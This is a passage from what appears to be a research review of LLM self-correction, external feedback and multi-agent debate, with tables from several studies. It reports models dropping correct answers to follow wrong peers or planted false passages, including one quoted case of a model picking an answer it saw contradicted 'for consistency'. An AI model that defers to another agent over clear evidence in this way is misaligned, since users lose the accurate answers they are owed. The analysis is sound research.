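A study that scores revisions by asking a model which it prefers could miss much of what external feedback achieves. In 205 cases in the same experiment, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error with feedback but not without it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to choose the better of the two revisions, it picked the one that fixed the error only 54.6 percent of the time. When it compared o3's original answers with the corrupted copies, it preferred the original at least 96 percent of the time. The revisions differed in many other ways, including style, and those differences seem to have reduced the error's influence on the choice.

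### Better explanations of the same failure

In programming tasks, researchers can hold the pass-or-fail verdict fixed and vary only the explanation of the failure. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had a model write a program and ran it against a set of tests. If the program failed, a feedback model read it and the error message and explained the fault, and the original model wrote a repair. The tests supplied outside information in every condition, including the one the researchers call self-repair.

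When a model relied on its own explanations, repairing programs had little or no advantage over writing the same total number of new ones. On APPS, a collection of coding challenges, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once as when it wrote 20 new programs. When it wrote two programs and generated ten repairs for each, it did 0.97 times as well as when it wrote 22 new ones. Starting with a varied set of programs mattered more than repairing a few of them many times.

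The researchers then had stronger models write the explanations. Code Llama, with 13 billion parameters, received them from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 received them from GPT-4. Each pairing did better than the weaker model did by repairing its programs on its own or by making fresh attempts, regardless of how many programs were allowed. The comparison doesn't show whether someone with access to GPT-4 should use it as an explainer or have it write the program.

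Human explanations gave the clearest result. Sixteen participants wrote two explanations for each of 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. Of the repairs based on human explanations, 52.6 percent passed the tests, compared with 33.3 percent of those based on GPT-4's own explanations. The pass rate rose from 19.3 to 45.7 percent on interview-level problems and from 3.7 to 14.7 percent on competition problems.

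GPT-4 can't have got this gain by copying code, because only two of the 80 human explanations contained any code or pseudocode beyond single expressions. Olausson and colleagues judged seven of the human explanations plainly inaccurate, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. People also admitted uncertainty in seven explanations, which GPT-4 never did. The sample is small and the models are now more than three years old, but the experiment is good evidence that the GPT-4 of 2023 could act on a diagnosis that it often couldn't make itself.

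### Giving a model the grading criteria

Essays and legal arguments can't be checked by running tests. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) covers such tasks with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, the humanities and California bar exam questions. Each problem has a checklist of yes/no criteria, about ten on average, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them. This standard is strict, since an answer with a 90 percent chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would pass only 35 percent of the time.

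Each of 34 models had five turns, for a first answer and up to four revisions. In self-refinement, the model received no feedback and decided for itself when to stop. In guided refinement, it received the criteria that its last answer had failed.

| Model | First answer | Self-refinement, turn 5 | Guided, turn 2 | Guided, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 30.1% |
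| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 43.2% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5% | 8.6% | 54.6% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 76.4% | 94.7% |

No model gained more than 2.6 points by itself, with a partial exception in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out much less reasoning after its first turn, and in one example it used a later turn to confirm that its earlier answer was consistent.

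Every model improved with guidance, but by very different amounts. Lee and colleagues write that most open-weight models with at least 70 billion parameters scored above 90 percent, but in their results table only DeepSeek-R1 did. The smallest models gained least, so a weak model can be unable to use the help it needs. A strong first answer did not guarantee good use of feedback either. GPT-5 began with the second-highest score and finished below Qwen2.5-72B, although a 10,000-token limit on the reasoning models may have held it back.

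Guidance supplies both what a complete answer must contain and which parts the model has missed. A further test supplied only the first, by giving models the whole checklist without indicating which criteria they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8 percent and Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2 percent. For each model, the checklist alone produced at least two-thirds of the advantage that guided refinement had over self-refinement.

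Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that models can revise but can't identify what to fix. A simpler explanation for open-ended questions is that a model that hasn't seen the grading criteria may leave out a required point without making any error in reasoning, and rereading its answer won't reveal the omission. The models also received the checklist only when revising, which is the kind of uneven comparison that Kamoi and colleagues criticized. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so some criteria may also give away part of the solution.

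Specific feedback still clearly helps. When models received only half of the criteria, they met those but continued to struggle with the rest. If a user points out three faults in a report, the model is unlikely to look for others.

### Tools and retrieval as the outside source

Comparisons of "internal" and "external" methods often don't involve a second model. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared correction methods on the CorrectBench benchmark, and their external methods use search engines, knowledge bases and other tools. The scores below are averages over several models, on about 100 questions from each test. RARR revises an answer using retrieved text.

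| Test | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0% | 81.1% | 63.9% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6% | 40.7% | 19.3% | 26.9% | 36.8% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 91.7% | 67.6% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| AQUA (algebra word problems) | 61.2% | 69.5% | 48.3% | 68.2% | 66.8% |
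| MATH | 75.1% | 81.8% | 65.0% | 81.4% | 82.8% |

The clearest comparison is between Reflexion with and without tools. Tools raised its score by 8 to 22 points, but much of that difference came from preventing revision from making answers worse. Reflexion scored well below the first answers on five of the six tests without tools, and 2 to 8 points above them with tools.

Tie and colleagues conclude that external methods generally gain more than internal ones, but this depends heavily on whether the internal average includes Reflexion without tools. External methods lead on all seven of the benchmark's tests (the six in the table and HumanEval) if it does, and on four if it doesn't. Self-Refine, which uses no tools, beat Reflexion with tools on four of the six tests in the table.

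The large gains on GPQA also look doubtful. The starting score of 18.6 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among GPQA's usual four options, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the scoring. On GSM8K, asking only for step-by-step working scored 92.0 percent, slightly more than Self-Refine. The main comparison doesn't include majority voting, so it can't show whether either kind of correction was worth the extra computation.

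### Repairing an answer or copying one

When a message contains an answer, a rise in the receiver's score doesn't show that the receiver repaired its own work, because it may have copied the answer. Suppose a receiver gets 60 of 100 questions right, its sender gets 80 right, and both are right on 50. Then only the sender is right on 30 questions, only the receiver is right on 10, and neither is right on 10. A receiver that copies every answer scores 80, and one that always picks the right answer when either model has it scores 90. Only a score above 90 proves that the receiver used the exchange to solve questions that neither model could solve alone.

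If a receiver improves from 60 to 75 but the sender scores above 75, the user would do better to take the sender's answers. The sender's own score is therefore the proper baseline whenever its answers are available. This baseline matters less if the sender gives only hints, or if the receiver has documents or permissions that the sender lacks.

*Interactive Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports enough scores to make this comparison. The researchers mainly study training, but they also paired models without that training on the 500 problems of MATH-500. In a debate, each model took the other's solution as advice before giving a final answer. In a more critical exchange, called Idea3, each model analyzed the other's solution, wrote an updated answer, and then compared it with its original one.

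| Pair (weaker, stronger) | Weaker: alone | Weaker: debate | Weaker: Idea3 | Stronger: alone | Stronger: debate | Stronger: Idea3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 75.6% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B | 49.8% | 66.2% | 62.0% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B | 75.6% | 80.0% | 77.8% | 81.2% | 81.0% | 82.0% |

The weaker model gained from debate in every pair, but it never reached the score its partner got alone. Llama finished 11.6 points short of Qwen2.5-7B and 15.0 points short of Qwen2.5-14B. Copying all of its partner's answers would have closed the gap, so it did not copy consistently.

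In the table, Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.4 points from debating a stronger model and lost 1.0 from debating a weaker one, so how much a model benefits depends on its partner as well as on its own ability.

The stronger models scored 0.6 to 1.0 points higher with Idea3 than in debate, and in one pair the stronger model beat its own unaided score. These differences amount to three to five problems out of 500 in a single run, so they could be chance. The extra step of weighing the original answer against the new one may also explain them better than criticism does. The caution that helps a model reject a poor message also makes it less likely to accept a good one, and the weaker models scored up to 4.2 points lower with Idea3 than in debate.

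### Why correct feedback can fail

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models use nearly ideal feedback. A solver model attempted a problem. If it failed, a feedback model that could see the reference answer wrote a message about the mistake, and the solver tried again, for up to ten rounds. The solvers were Llama 3.3, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking. The tests included competition mathematics (AIME 2024), GPQA, TriviaQA and two versions of MMLU.

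Because solvers retried only the problems they had got wrong, their scores could rise but not fall. The Llama models did best with feedback from a strong model, less well with their own reflections, and worst with a bare verdict. But every solver leveled off below the accuracy it would have reached by making full use of the feedback.

Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini sort the problems that Claude 3.7 still hadn't solved after ten rounds by cause of failure. "Resistance" means the solver failed to use sound feedback. "Poor feedback" means the feedback was wrong or unclear, or missed the step that mattered.

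| Test | Claude 3.7: resistance | Claude 3.7: poor feedback | With extended thinking: resistance | With extended thinking: poor feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 64.6% | 28.0% | 62.8% | 30.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 25.0% | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| GPQA | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

People who checked a sample of these labels agreed with 96 percent of them. The figures are shares of the unsolved problems only, and AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so "100 percent" there may mean only a few problems. On MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, poor feedback accounted for a quarter or more of the failures, even though the model giving it could see the right answer, so access to the answer doesn't guarantee a useful explanation of the mistake.

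These results are more consistent with RefineBench's than they first appear, because in both experiments models used most of the help they were given but not all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 93.3 percent of RefineBench's problems with guidance, but that feedback named the criteria that decided the score.

When asked whether they understood the feedback, the solvers answered yes more than 95 percent of the time. They also agreed to update their beliefs more than 96 percent of the time, but they then repeated their mistakes.

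Confidence was the best predictor of resistance. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped those that agreed, and estimated the probability *p*ᵢ of each group. The semantic entropy is

*H* = −∑ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

If every sample says 385, *H* is zero. If 385 and 395 are equally likely, it is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). They compared this with the share of initially wrong answers that the feedback eventually fixed, calculated as

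(final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy).

That share was close to zero where entropy was lowest and rose to between 0.4 and 0.8 where entropy was higher. But the way entropy was measured may account for part of this relationship. According to the paper, the solver was given the feedback before it produced its 50 answers. A solver that ignored the feedback and repeated its old answer would count as confident, regardless of how confident it was before the feedback.

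Other explanations had less support. Models were no more resistant to correction on questions about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and their answers to problems that needed more steps were not notably harder to correct. Different models also kept failing on largely different questions, which is evidence against the idea that some questions are inherently beyond correction.

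Two remedies helped a little. The first made the Llama 4 models' word choices more random with each round, which produced more varied answers but few additional right ones. The second added a filter to this. The model generated 25 answers, software discarded any that had already failed, and the final answer was picked at random from the rest. Accuracy rose on every test where this was tried but still fell short of the target.

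On multiple-choice questions, the filter works by elimination, so it can succeed even if the model doesn't use the feedback. GPQA questions have four options, so if one is still unsolved after ten rounds, then in most rounds all 25 samples must have repeated answers that had already failed.

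## When another model's message is wrong

Suppose the first model correctly answers 395 to the hall problem, then reads a second model's working that ends in 385. If it drops its own answer whenever it sees a different one, it loses a right answer here, although the same habit would help if its own answer were wrong and the message correct. The receiver usually has no answer key, so the value of a message depends on how often the sender is right and how the receiver treats good and bad messages.

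### Six peers who agree

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both reactions in one experiment. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw short statements from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)", and answered again. In some conditions, all six peers chose the right option or all six chose the same wrong one. In the mixed condition, three chose the right option and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

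| Model | *h*, mixed peers | *h*, all peers wrong | *b*, mixed peers | *b*, all peers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with mixed peers, unanimous wrong peers raised the harmful revision rate by 47.3 points, while unanimous correct peers raised the beneficial revision rate by only 18.8 points.

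They caution that the peers offered no reasons, and a message without reasons may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not to help it solve a question it missed. They also note that the two rates come from different questions, and that the questions a model initially missed are probably harder.

The choice of baseline also widens the gap. In the mixed condition, the right option had three votes and no wrong option had more than one, so the mixed peers were already helping models keep right answers and correct wrong ones. Without that baseline, the comparison is between 62.9 and 51.5 percent. Qwen accepted unanimous correct peers slightly more often than unanimous wrong ones, so it was about equally easy to mislead and to correct.

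Some of the revisions had nothing to do with the peers' answers. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3 percent of their answers, and Mistral and Llama changed about 44 percent.

When peers unanimously gave the same wrong answer, models also switched 56.8 percent of their already wrong answers to it, compared with 20.7 percent with mixed peers. These switches do not change a model's accuracy, but they can hurt a later vote because wrong answers that agree are harder to outvote than scattered ones.

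### How accurate a sender has to be

Let *q* be the probability that the message is right and *A* the probability that the receiver's first answer is right. Let *u* be the share of wrong answers that the receiver corrects after a right message, and *h* the share of right answers that it abandons after a wrong one. Assume that the two models make their errors independently, that a right message never spoils a right answer, and that a wrong message never repairs a wrong one. Then

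gain = (1 − *A*)*qu* and loss = *A*(1 − *q*)*h*,

so the message helps when

*q*/(1 − *q*) > (*A*/(1 − *A*)) × (*h*/*u*).

This is the break-even condition for self-correction with the sender's odds of being right added. With the average rates for unanimous peers, *h* is 0.629 and *u* is 0.515, which gives these minimum values of *q*:

| Receiver's accuracy, *A* | Message must be right more often than |
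|---|---|
| 40% | 45% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 92% |

The table is only an illustration. It assumes independent errors and constant rates. The rates come from small models facing six peers that all agree, so *q* here is the accuracy of a unanimous group, not of a single sender.

If *h* and *u* were equal, the sender would only have to be more accurate than the receiver (*q* > *A*). Most of the requirement in the table therefore comes from the receiver's own accuracy, and the models' greater tendency to accept wrong messages adds only two to five points. Gemma's ratio of *h* to *u* is much higher, so at 80 percent accuracy it would need messages that are right 94 percent of the time. But Gemma changes so few answers that even a poor sender would lower its accuracy only slightly.

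Real models often make the same mistakes, so the independence assumption is doubtful. Without it, let *d* be the share of all questions that the receiver gets right and the sender gets wrong. The change in accuracy is then

(*q* − *A*)*u* − *d*(*h* − *u*).

The first term is the gain from a more accurate sender. The second is the loss from being easier to mislead than to correct, and it applies only where the sender is wrong and the receiver is right. Shared errors make *d* smaller, which moves the required accuracy closer to *A*.

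Under either version, a sender must be more accurate to help an accurate receiver than to help an inaccurate one. This supports part of the common belief about capable and weak models, since a sender that helps a weak receiver may harm a strong one.

### One wrong message against good evidence

That experiment was a crude test because the simulated peers gave no reasons, and the models had nothing to check the peers' answers against. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used messages written by a real model and gave the receiving models reliable evidence, such as the passages containing the answer. They tested five receivers on five benchmarks: BIRD (writing database queries), DROP (reading comprehension), and HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA (questions that require facts from several passages). The receivers answered with the sender's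 message hidden, shown, or rewritten to reach a different conclusion.

A question counted as solvable if the receiver got it right in at least two of three attempts without a message. There were 2,667 such cases, counting each receiver separately, and the message overturned the correct answer in 297 of them, or 11.1 percent. The rate ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32 percent for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

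The receivers mostly copied the sender's mistake. In 77 of 82 audited cases, the receiver's new answer matched the sender's wrong answer. The audit mainly covered HotpotQA, but a wider count supports this finding, since the sender was wrong in 250 of 279 overturned cases. In the other 29, the sender's message was correct, so about a tenth of the overturned cases have some other cause.

The next table shows what the same sender, GPT-4o-mini, did for weaker and stronger receivers.

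| Receiver and test | Sender right | Receiver right alone | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Net change (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 2WikiMultihopQA | 86.7% | 67 of 120 | 1 | 29 | +28 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, 2WikiMultihopQA | 86.7% | 100 of 120 | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MuSiQue | 56.2% | 77 of 160 | 9 | 23 | +14 |
| Kimi K2.6, MuSiQue | 56.2% | 109 of 160 | 24 | 11 | −13 |
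| GPT-4o-mini, BIRD | 38.7% | 58 of 150 | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| Kimi K2.6, BIRD | 38.7% | 75 of 150 | 24 | 6 | −18 |

On each test, the messages helped the receiver with the lower score and hurt the one with the higher score. Because the gains and losses nearly cancel, the average effect across all receivers and benchmarks is indistinguishable from zero. Gong and colleagues estimate it at −0.6 points.

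The gains for GPT-4o-mini call for some caution because it was both sender and receiver. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 86.7 percent as the sender but 56 percent as a receiver without a message. The receiver's prompt was to extract a final answer, so the sender's written working may have supplied reasoning that the receiver could have done itself with a different prompt.

Reversing the conclusion shows how closely the receiver followed the message. These are the scores from one run on HotpotQA:

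| Questions | No message | Original message | Conclusion reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that the sender got right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| 100 that the sender got wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |

The rewriting also changed much of the supporting reasoning, so a smaller edit gives a cleaner test. Gong and colleagues took correct messages and changed only the final answer line and at most one other sentence. A receiver that checked the reasoning would have found that the last line no longer followed from it. GPT-4o-mini still lost 12 of 48 right answers on MuSiQue and 9 of 81 on HotpotQA. Kimi K2.6 lost only 3 of 49 and 2 of 83 on the same datasets. On BIRD, three receivers together lost 1 of 113, so receivers do not always copy the last line.

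The receivers that wrote out their reasoning usually read the evidence. One HotpotQA question was which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the United States. According to the passages, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered Richter when it worked alone. After receiving a message that chose Wang, it cited both birthplaces, wrote that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then chose Wang "for consistency". Two annotators read 60 such traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 and found that nearly all cited relevant evidence before following the sender's error.

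### Stronger senders and useful mistakes

A stronger sender makes fewer errors and so overturns fewer right answers. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 5.7 points lower when it received messages from the same model, which was right half the time. It scored 2.3 points higher when the messages came from GPT-5.4, which was right 84.5 percent of the time, though that gain was small enough to be due to chance. The stronger sender's errors could still replace right answers with wrong ones.

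A sender's usefulness doesn't depend only on its accuracy, though. On MuSiQue, Kimi K2.6 was right less often than GPT-4o-mini (45.6 versus 56.2 percent), but its messages raised the receiver's score by 20.4 points, compared with 7.7 for GPT-4o-mini's. Kimi wrote out about four times as much reasoning.

Even Kimi's wrong messages helped on average. Kimi got 87 questions wrong. Its messages lowered the receiver's score by 22.8 points on the 18 of these that the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most cases where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's working. The break-even condition above does not count cases where a wrong message helps, so it is too strict for messages that contain long, partly correct reasoning.

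### Debates between strong and weak models

In a debate, every model both sends and receives messages. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each model answered a question, read the others' answers and reasons, and revised its own answer, for two rounds. The researchers compared the majority vote before the debate with the one after it. They used 100 questions from each of three tests and repeated the experiment five times.

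| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
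| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, no vote | 74.8% | 82.6% | 93.2% |

Debate lowered the score in 21 of 30 combinations of group and test, counting three groups that are not in the table. Many of the changes are no larger than the uncertainty in the scores, but the losses in the group with two Llamas and a Mistral are too consistent to dismiss. A single GPT-4o-mini helped two Llamas on arithmetic. But someone with access to GPT-4o-mini had little reason to hold the debate, because no mixed group clearly beat that model working alone.

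Wynn and colleagues also found that individual answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This difference partly reflects how many answers were right to begin with, so it doesn't by itself show that the models were easier to mislead than to correct. A more informative result is that a model was most likely to abandon a right answer when none of the others agreed with it, and less likely as more of them did.

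The researchers tried to counter this by telling each model that it would receive a payoff for a correct answer and should maximize that payoff. The prompt didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases they increased.

### Debate compared with voting

Voting also combines several answers, but each model answers without seeing the others' answers, so a wrong answer can't lead another model to change a right one. GPT-3.5 did better with voting than with debate in the 2023 experiments by Huang and colleagues.

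*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theoretical reason. It models debate as agents updating their beliefs after reading their peers' responses. If *p*ₜ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*, then under the model's assumptions

expected value of *p*ₜ₊₁, given *p*ₜ, = *p*ₜ.

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Debate can change individual beliefs, but it doesn't raise or lower them on average. If three copies of a model are each right 70 percent of the time, a copy that adopts the answer of a randomly chosen peer is still right 70 percent of the time. A majority vote over the three independent answers raises that to 78.4 percent, as in the earlier example, so the improvement comes from the vote.

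The theorem depends on how agents update. Debate will help if they accept right answers more readily than wrong ones, and hurt if they do the opposite. Finding out which happens requires experiments.

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. Each method beat a single step-by-step answer in at most 20 percent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, majority voting outscored all five debate methods on five of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible. Two debate methods beat voting on MATH, and one did on AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions.

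Part of the shortfall comes from the prompts. Two of the debate methods didn't include an instruction to reason step by step, while the voting method did. That instruction alone raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MMLU from 65.3 to 80.7 percent when the model gave one answer per question.

Another result is easier to trust because it compares debate methods with each other. The methods that corrected more wrong answers also changed more right answers to wrong ones. AgentVerse did very well on the programming test HumanEval, but it ran the programs and showed the agents the results, so its advantage probably came from running the code.

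*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports results slightly more favorable to debate. Across seven text benchmarks, the simplest debate method beat voting by an average of 0.5 to 1.3 points with four models and trailed it by 0.2 points with a fifth. Voting used five samples, while debate used three agents over two rounds and many more tokens, because each agent had to read the others' responses. A method that made agents argue against one another did much worse. With it, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 38.2 percent, compared with 51.0 percent when it answered directly.

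They also examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's errors. In another 17, the right answer came up during the debate but wasn't selected as the final answer.

Mixing different models could in principle reduce shared errors. Zhang and colleagues let each agent draw its responses at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. This raised the average score of every debate method they tried above the average for the two models used separately. The best mixed debate averaged 76.7 percent over the nine benchmarks, but GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0 percent with a single step-by-step answer, so this result is not a reason to prefer debate. Li and colleagues found that mixed groups beat the best group of identical models in only one of six comparisons.

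Debate has a clearer advantage when most of the agents start with the same bad information. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a debate. They compared the debate with a vote over the answers of three agents working independently, giving the passage to the same number of agents. The agents were copies of one of three open-weight models, and the questions tested common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgment.

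With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent persuaded some of its peers, whereas a vote would have overruled it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat voting by up to 24 points. Two of the models often recovered in this way. Llama-3.3-70B did so less often, and it did worse in debate than in voting on the common-sense questions. The researchers chose passages that two other models had judged misleading, so ordinary errors would probably have smaller effects.

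Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent were no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. It did more damage because it disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last. The group adopted its answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17 percent when it spoke first.

Voting is also preferable where the two methods score about the same, because it uses fewer tokens. A three-agent debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while the vote used 900 to 4,800.

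### Prompts that are meant to filter messages

A good filter would lower *h* without lowering *u*. A reflection prompt might seem to do this, since it asks the receiver to think again about what it has just read. Qu and colleagues added one after the models had seen their peers. The harmful rate under unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9 to 41.2 percent, but the beneficial rate under unanimous correct peers fell from 52.7 to 33.4 percent. (The starting rates differ slightly from those above because they include trials in which one peer had a title such as "team leader".)

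Both rates fell by a little over a third, so their ratio barely changed, from 1.21 to 1.23. By the break-even condition, a receiver with 80 percent accuracy would need a sender that is right about 83 percent of the time, with or without reflection. Reflection mostly made models return to their first answers, so it would limit the damage from a poor sender but also remove much of the benefit of a good one. This differs from the resistance to correct feedback described earlier, because the models had accepted the correction before giving it up.

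Asking for step-by-step reasoning did slightly better, reducing the harmful rate to 36.5 percent and the beneficial rate to 32.5 percent, for a ratio of 1.12. Writing out reasons for its first answer makes a model less likely to abandon that answer when peers disagree, whether the answer is right or wrong. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, step-by-step reasoning had no reliable effect on natural errors. On HotpotQA, the share of right answers that GPT-5.4 abandoned rose from 15 to 32 percent.

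Changing the message's apparent sender made little difference. GPT-4o-mini was tested on 64 HotpotQA questions that it could solve alone and the sender had got wrong. It abandoned 17 right answers when the message was labelled as coming from a "teammate", 16 when it was labelled as coming from an "unverified tool", and 18 when there was no label. It also abandoned 16 when instructed to put the evidence above the draft. With no message, it abandoned one. Labels did matter when Chen and colleagues moved a false claim out of a model's own thoughts, but all the messages here already came from outside the model.

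Titles had a modest effect on Qu and colleagues' smaller models. When one of the mixed peers had a title, the harmful rate rose from 15.6 to 20.6 percent. They also report that raising the number of titled peers from one to five made models about 30 points more likely to switch to those peers' answer, right or wrong. But the peers without titles all supported the opposite answer, so the votes for the titled peers' answer also rose from one to five. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the titles from that of the extra votes.

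Asking the receiver to commit to an answer before it saw the message didn't protect it either, according to Gong and colleagues.

Becker and colleagues found that it helped to add a sentence warning the agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting. When the passage was true, the warning didn't change accuracy significantly. It may have worked because these agents could set the passage aside and rely on what they already knew. Adding another agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy.

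### Removing suspect messages

If the receiver can't filter its messages, another system could remove the bad ones first. Removal has a cost, because some of the removed messages will be correct. Let *g* be the gain in accuracy from removing a wrong message, *c* the loss from removing a right one, and *p* the detector's precision, meaning the share of the messages it flags that really are wrong. Removal pays when *pg* exceeds (1 − *p*)*c*, or

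*p* > *c*/(*c* + *g*).

On BIRD, Gong and colleagues found that removing wrong messages gained 10.9 points and removing right ones lost 20.7. For a detector to help overall, about 66 percent of the messages it removes must therefore be wrong. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain was 1.7 points and the loss 25.4, so the threshold is 94 percent. This second threshold is rough because the sender got only 16 of those questions wrong.

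They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector. It read each message along with the evidence and judged whether the conclusion was likely to be wrong.

| | BIRD | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's precision | 91.8% | 81.1% | 35.0% |
| Share of wrong messages caught | 60.9% | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Accuracy with every message kept | 40.0% | 53.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy with flagged messages removed | 46.0% | 55.3% | 73.0% |
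| Same, with a different receiver for flagged questions | 49.3% | 61.4% | 76.9% |

The results follow the rule. Removal helped on BIRD, where the detector's precision was well above the required level, and slightly hurt on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it was far below. With 120 to 160 questions per test, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Precision depends on the sender as well as the detector. When 87 percent of the messages are right, as on 2WikiMultihopQA, even a modest false-alarm rate means that most flagged messages are correct. Selective removal is therefore harder to justify when the sender is more accurate.

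Gong and colleagues also tried keeping the message and attaching a warning. Receivers recovered more right answers when the warning identified the sender's wrong answer and the evidence that contradicted it than when it gave a general caution. A warning about an invented error didn't help. Writing the useful warning required more information than an oracle label provides, because the writer had to know why the message was wrong as well as that it was wrong.

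A system that can judge every message may also be able to answer the questions itself. Gong and colleagues don't report Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score on BIRD, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same family, solved 57.3 percent of the questions without any message. That is 8 percentage points more than the best combination of sender, detector and replacement receiver in the table.

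## Whether more capable models correct themselves more

The claim that more capable models correct themselves more could mean that they repair a larger share of their errors (a higher *b*), that they spoil a smaller share of their right answers (a lower *h*), or that revision adds more points to their scores. A model can do better than another on one measure and worse on the others. Suppose a strong model gets 90 of 100 questions right, then repairs 2 of its 10 errors and spoils 1 right answer. A weak model gets 40 right, then repairs 15 of its 60 errors and spoils 4 right answers. The weak model gains more points (11 against 1) and repairs a larger share of its errors (25 percent against 20), but it also spoils a larger share of its right answers (10 percent against about 1).

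### Larger models spoil fewer right answers

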